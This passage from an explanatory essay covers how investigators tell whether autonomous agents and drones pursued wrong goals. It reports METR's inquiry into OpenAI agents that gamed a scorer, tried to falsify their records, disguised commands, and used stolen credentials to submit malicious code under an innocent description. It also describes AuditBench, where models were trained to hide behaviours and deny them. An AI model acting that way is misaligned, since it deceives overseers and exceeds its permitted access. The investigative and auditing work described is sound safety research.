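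METR could use the transcripts to separate the agents' goal from their false beliefs. The goal was a passing score, and the agents took such an elaborate route to it because they were wrong about the scorer. A radar track of a corridor drone would not be enough to make this distinction.

The evidence still had gaps. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent disguised its actions by showing one command while running another. All the disguised actions that METR found were small tests. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, which made it better evidence than it might otherwise have been.

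There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

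METR also could not run a replay test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it removed the best means of checking the explanation. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained about this and about the narrow scope. One also objected that OpenAI could remove material from a supposedly independent report. METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

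The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so METR could judge what the agents were pursuing in July but not why they had learned to pursue it. If training had rewarded passing scores regardless of how the agents obtained them, the behaviour would be specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July, just before the investigation began, METR had asked AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how those motives arose in training.

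Far less is public about a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. American forces were using Maven, the system that had struggled with images of Ukraine, to help find targets. Newsweek reported in November that accounts from US officials pointed to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reports that Palantir, which supplies Maven, says nothing shows its software was to blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

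Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike whether or not the software worked properly. To tell whether the software failed, an outsider would need the file on the target, the software's recommendation and a record of what the people who approved the strike saw. No public account suggests a wrong goal, but the public evidence could not rule one out.

### Investigators who hold the model

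An owner normally has a copy of the agent's software even when the enemy has the wreckage. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much investigators can learn from the model itself. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained each model not to admit the behaviour. Another AI system then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

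The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied pieces of raw text for the suspect model to continue. The continuations sometimes revealed material that the model had learned to withhold in conversation. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped less overall. The hardest models to investigate were those that had learned their behaviour from examples and then received the stronger training against confession. On those models, the average success rate across the tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

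Finding evidence was easier than interpreting it. One model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. An air force could similarly have a complete list of its drones' detours and still misinterpret the pattern as an attraction to strong signals.

The test was easier than a real inquiry because every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator knew this. The success rates therefore do not show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Suppose an air force had a method that caught 58% of wrong goals but also flagged 20% of sound drones. If a drone had a 5% chance of having a wrong goal before the inquiry, a flag would raise that chance to only about 13%.

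In other ways the figures may be too pessimistic. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, and the researchers expect better use of the tools to improve the results. The models had also learned to resist questioning, which would not be expected of a drone's network. But the researchers had planted the behaviours through narrow training, and a goal an agent learned by itself might be harder to detect.

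AuditBench's investigator also had no incident to explain. Engineers with a wreck or a sensor recording know where to look, so they can start with the situation in which the agent failed and change one fact at a time.

### The records an owner would need

The replay test depends on what the owner saved before anyone suspected a wrong goal. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute proposes tying each of a weapon's actions to the evidence that justified it. The proposal is meant to stop a weapon from firing on outdated permission, but the same records would let investigators reconstruct a decision. For the corridor drones, the air force would need at least the following.

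- The raw sensor data, including the decoy's signal, because a log that contains only the classifier's label cannot show whether the label was reasonable.
- The exact version of the network that flew, kept in working order after the incident. An air force that reloads its drones' software as a precaution should first keep a copy of what was there.
- The drone's estimate of its position, the target it was tracking and the actions its software permitted at each moment. The article warns that an enemy who switches a jammer on and off could make a weapon gain and lose permission to attack, which might look like erratic behaviour by the weapon.
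- The orders and messages that the drone received, and the times and places at which friendly units were jamming or shooting at drones.
- Flights on which nothing went wrong. Without them, nobody can estimate how often a drone with the right goal would strike a decoy, and the figure of 0.3 in the calculation would be a guess.
- The training records, which show which situations the drones had met and whether any of them could have distinguished the two goals.

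The air force should store these records where the agent cannot alter them, since OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. It should also separate what investigators observed from what they concluded. An entry such as "left the corridor at 14:05 and flew 30 kilometres to a transmitter" will still be useful if investigators later reject "enemy action" as the explanation.

Some of this material has to be on board during the flight, so the enemy may recover it if the drone comes down on their ground. Encryption would help, but the Russian developers of the drones that fell in Zaporizhzhia did not use it. An enemy who recovered a working network and its sensor recordings could run the replay test and might learn what goal the drone was pursuing before its owner did.
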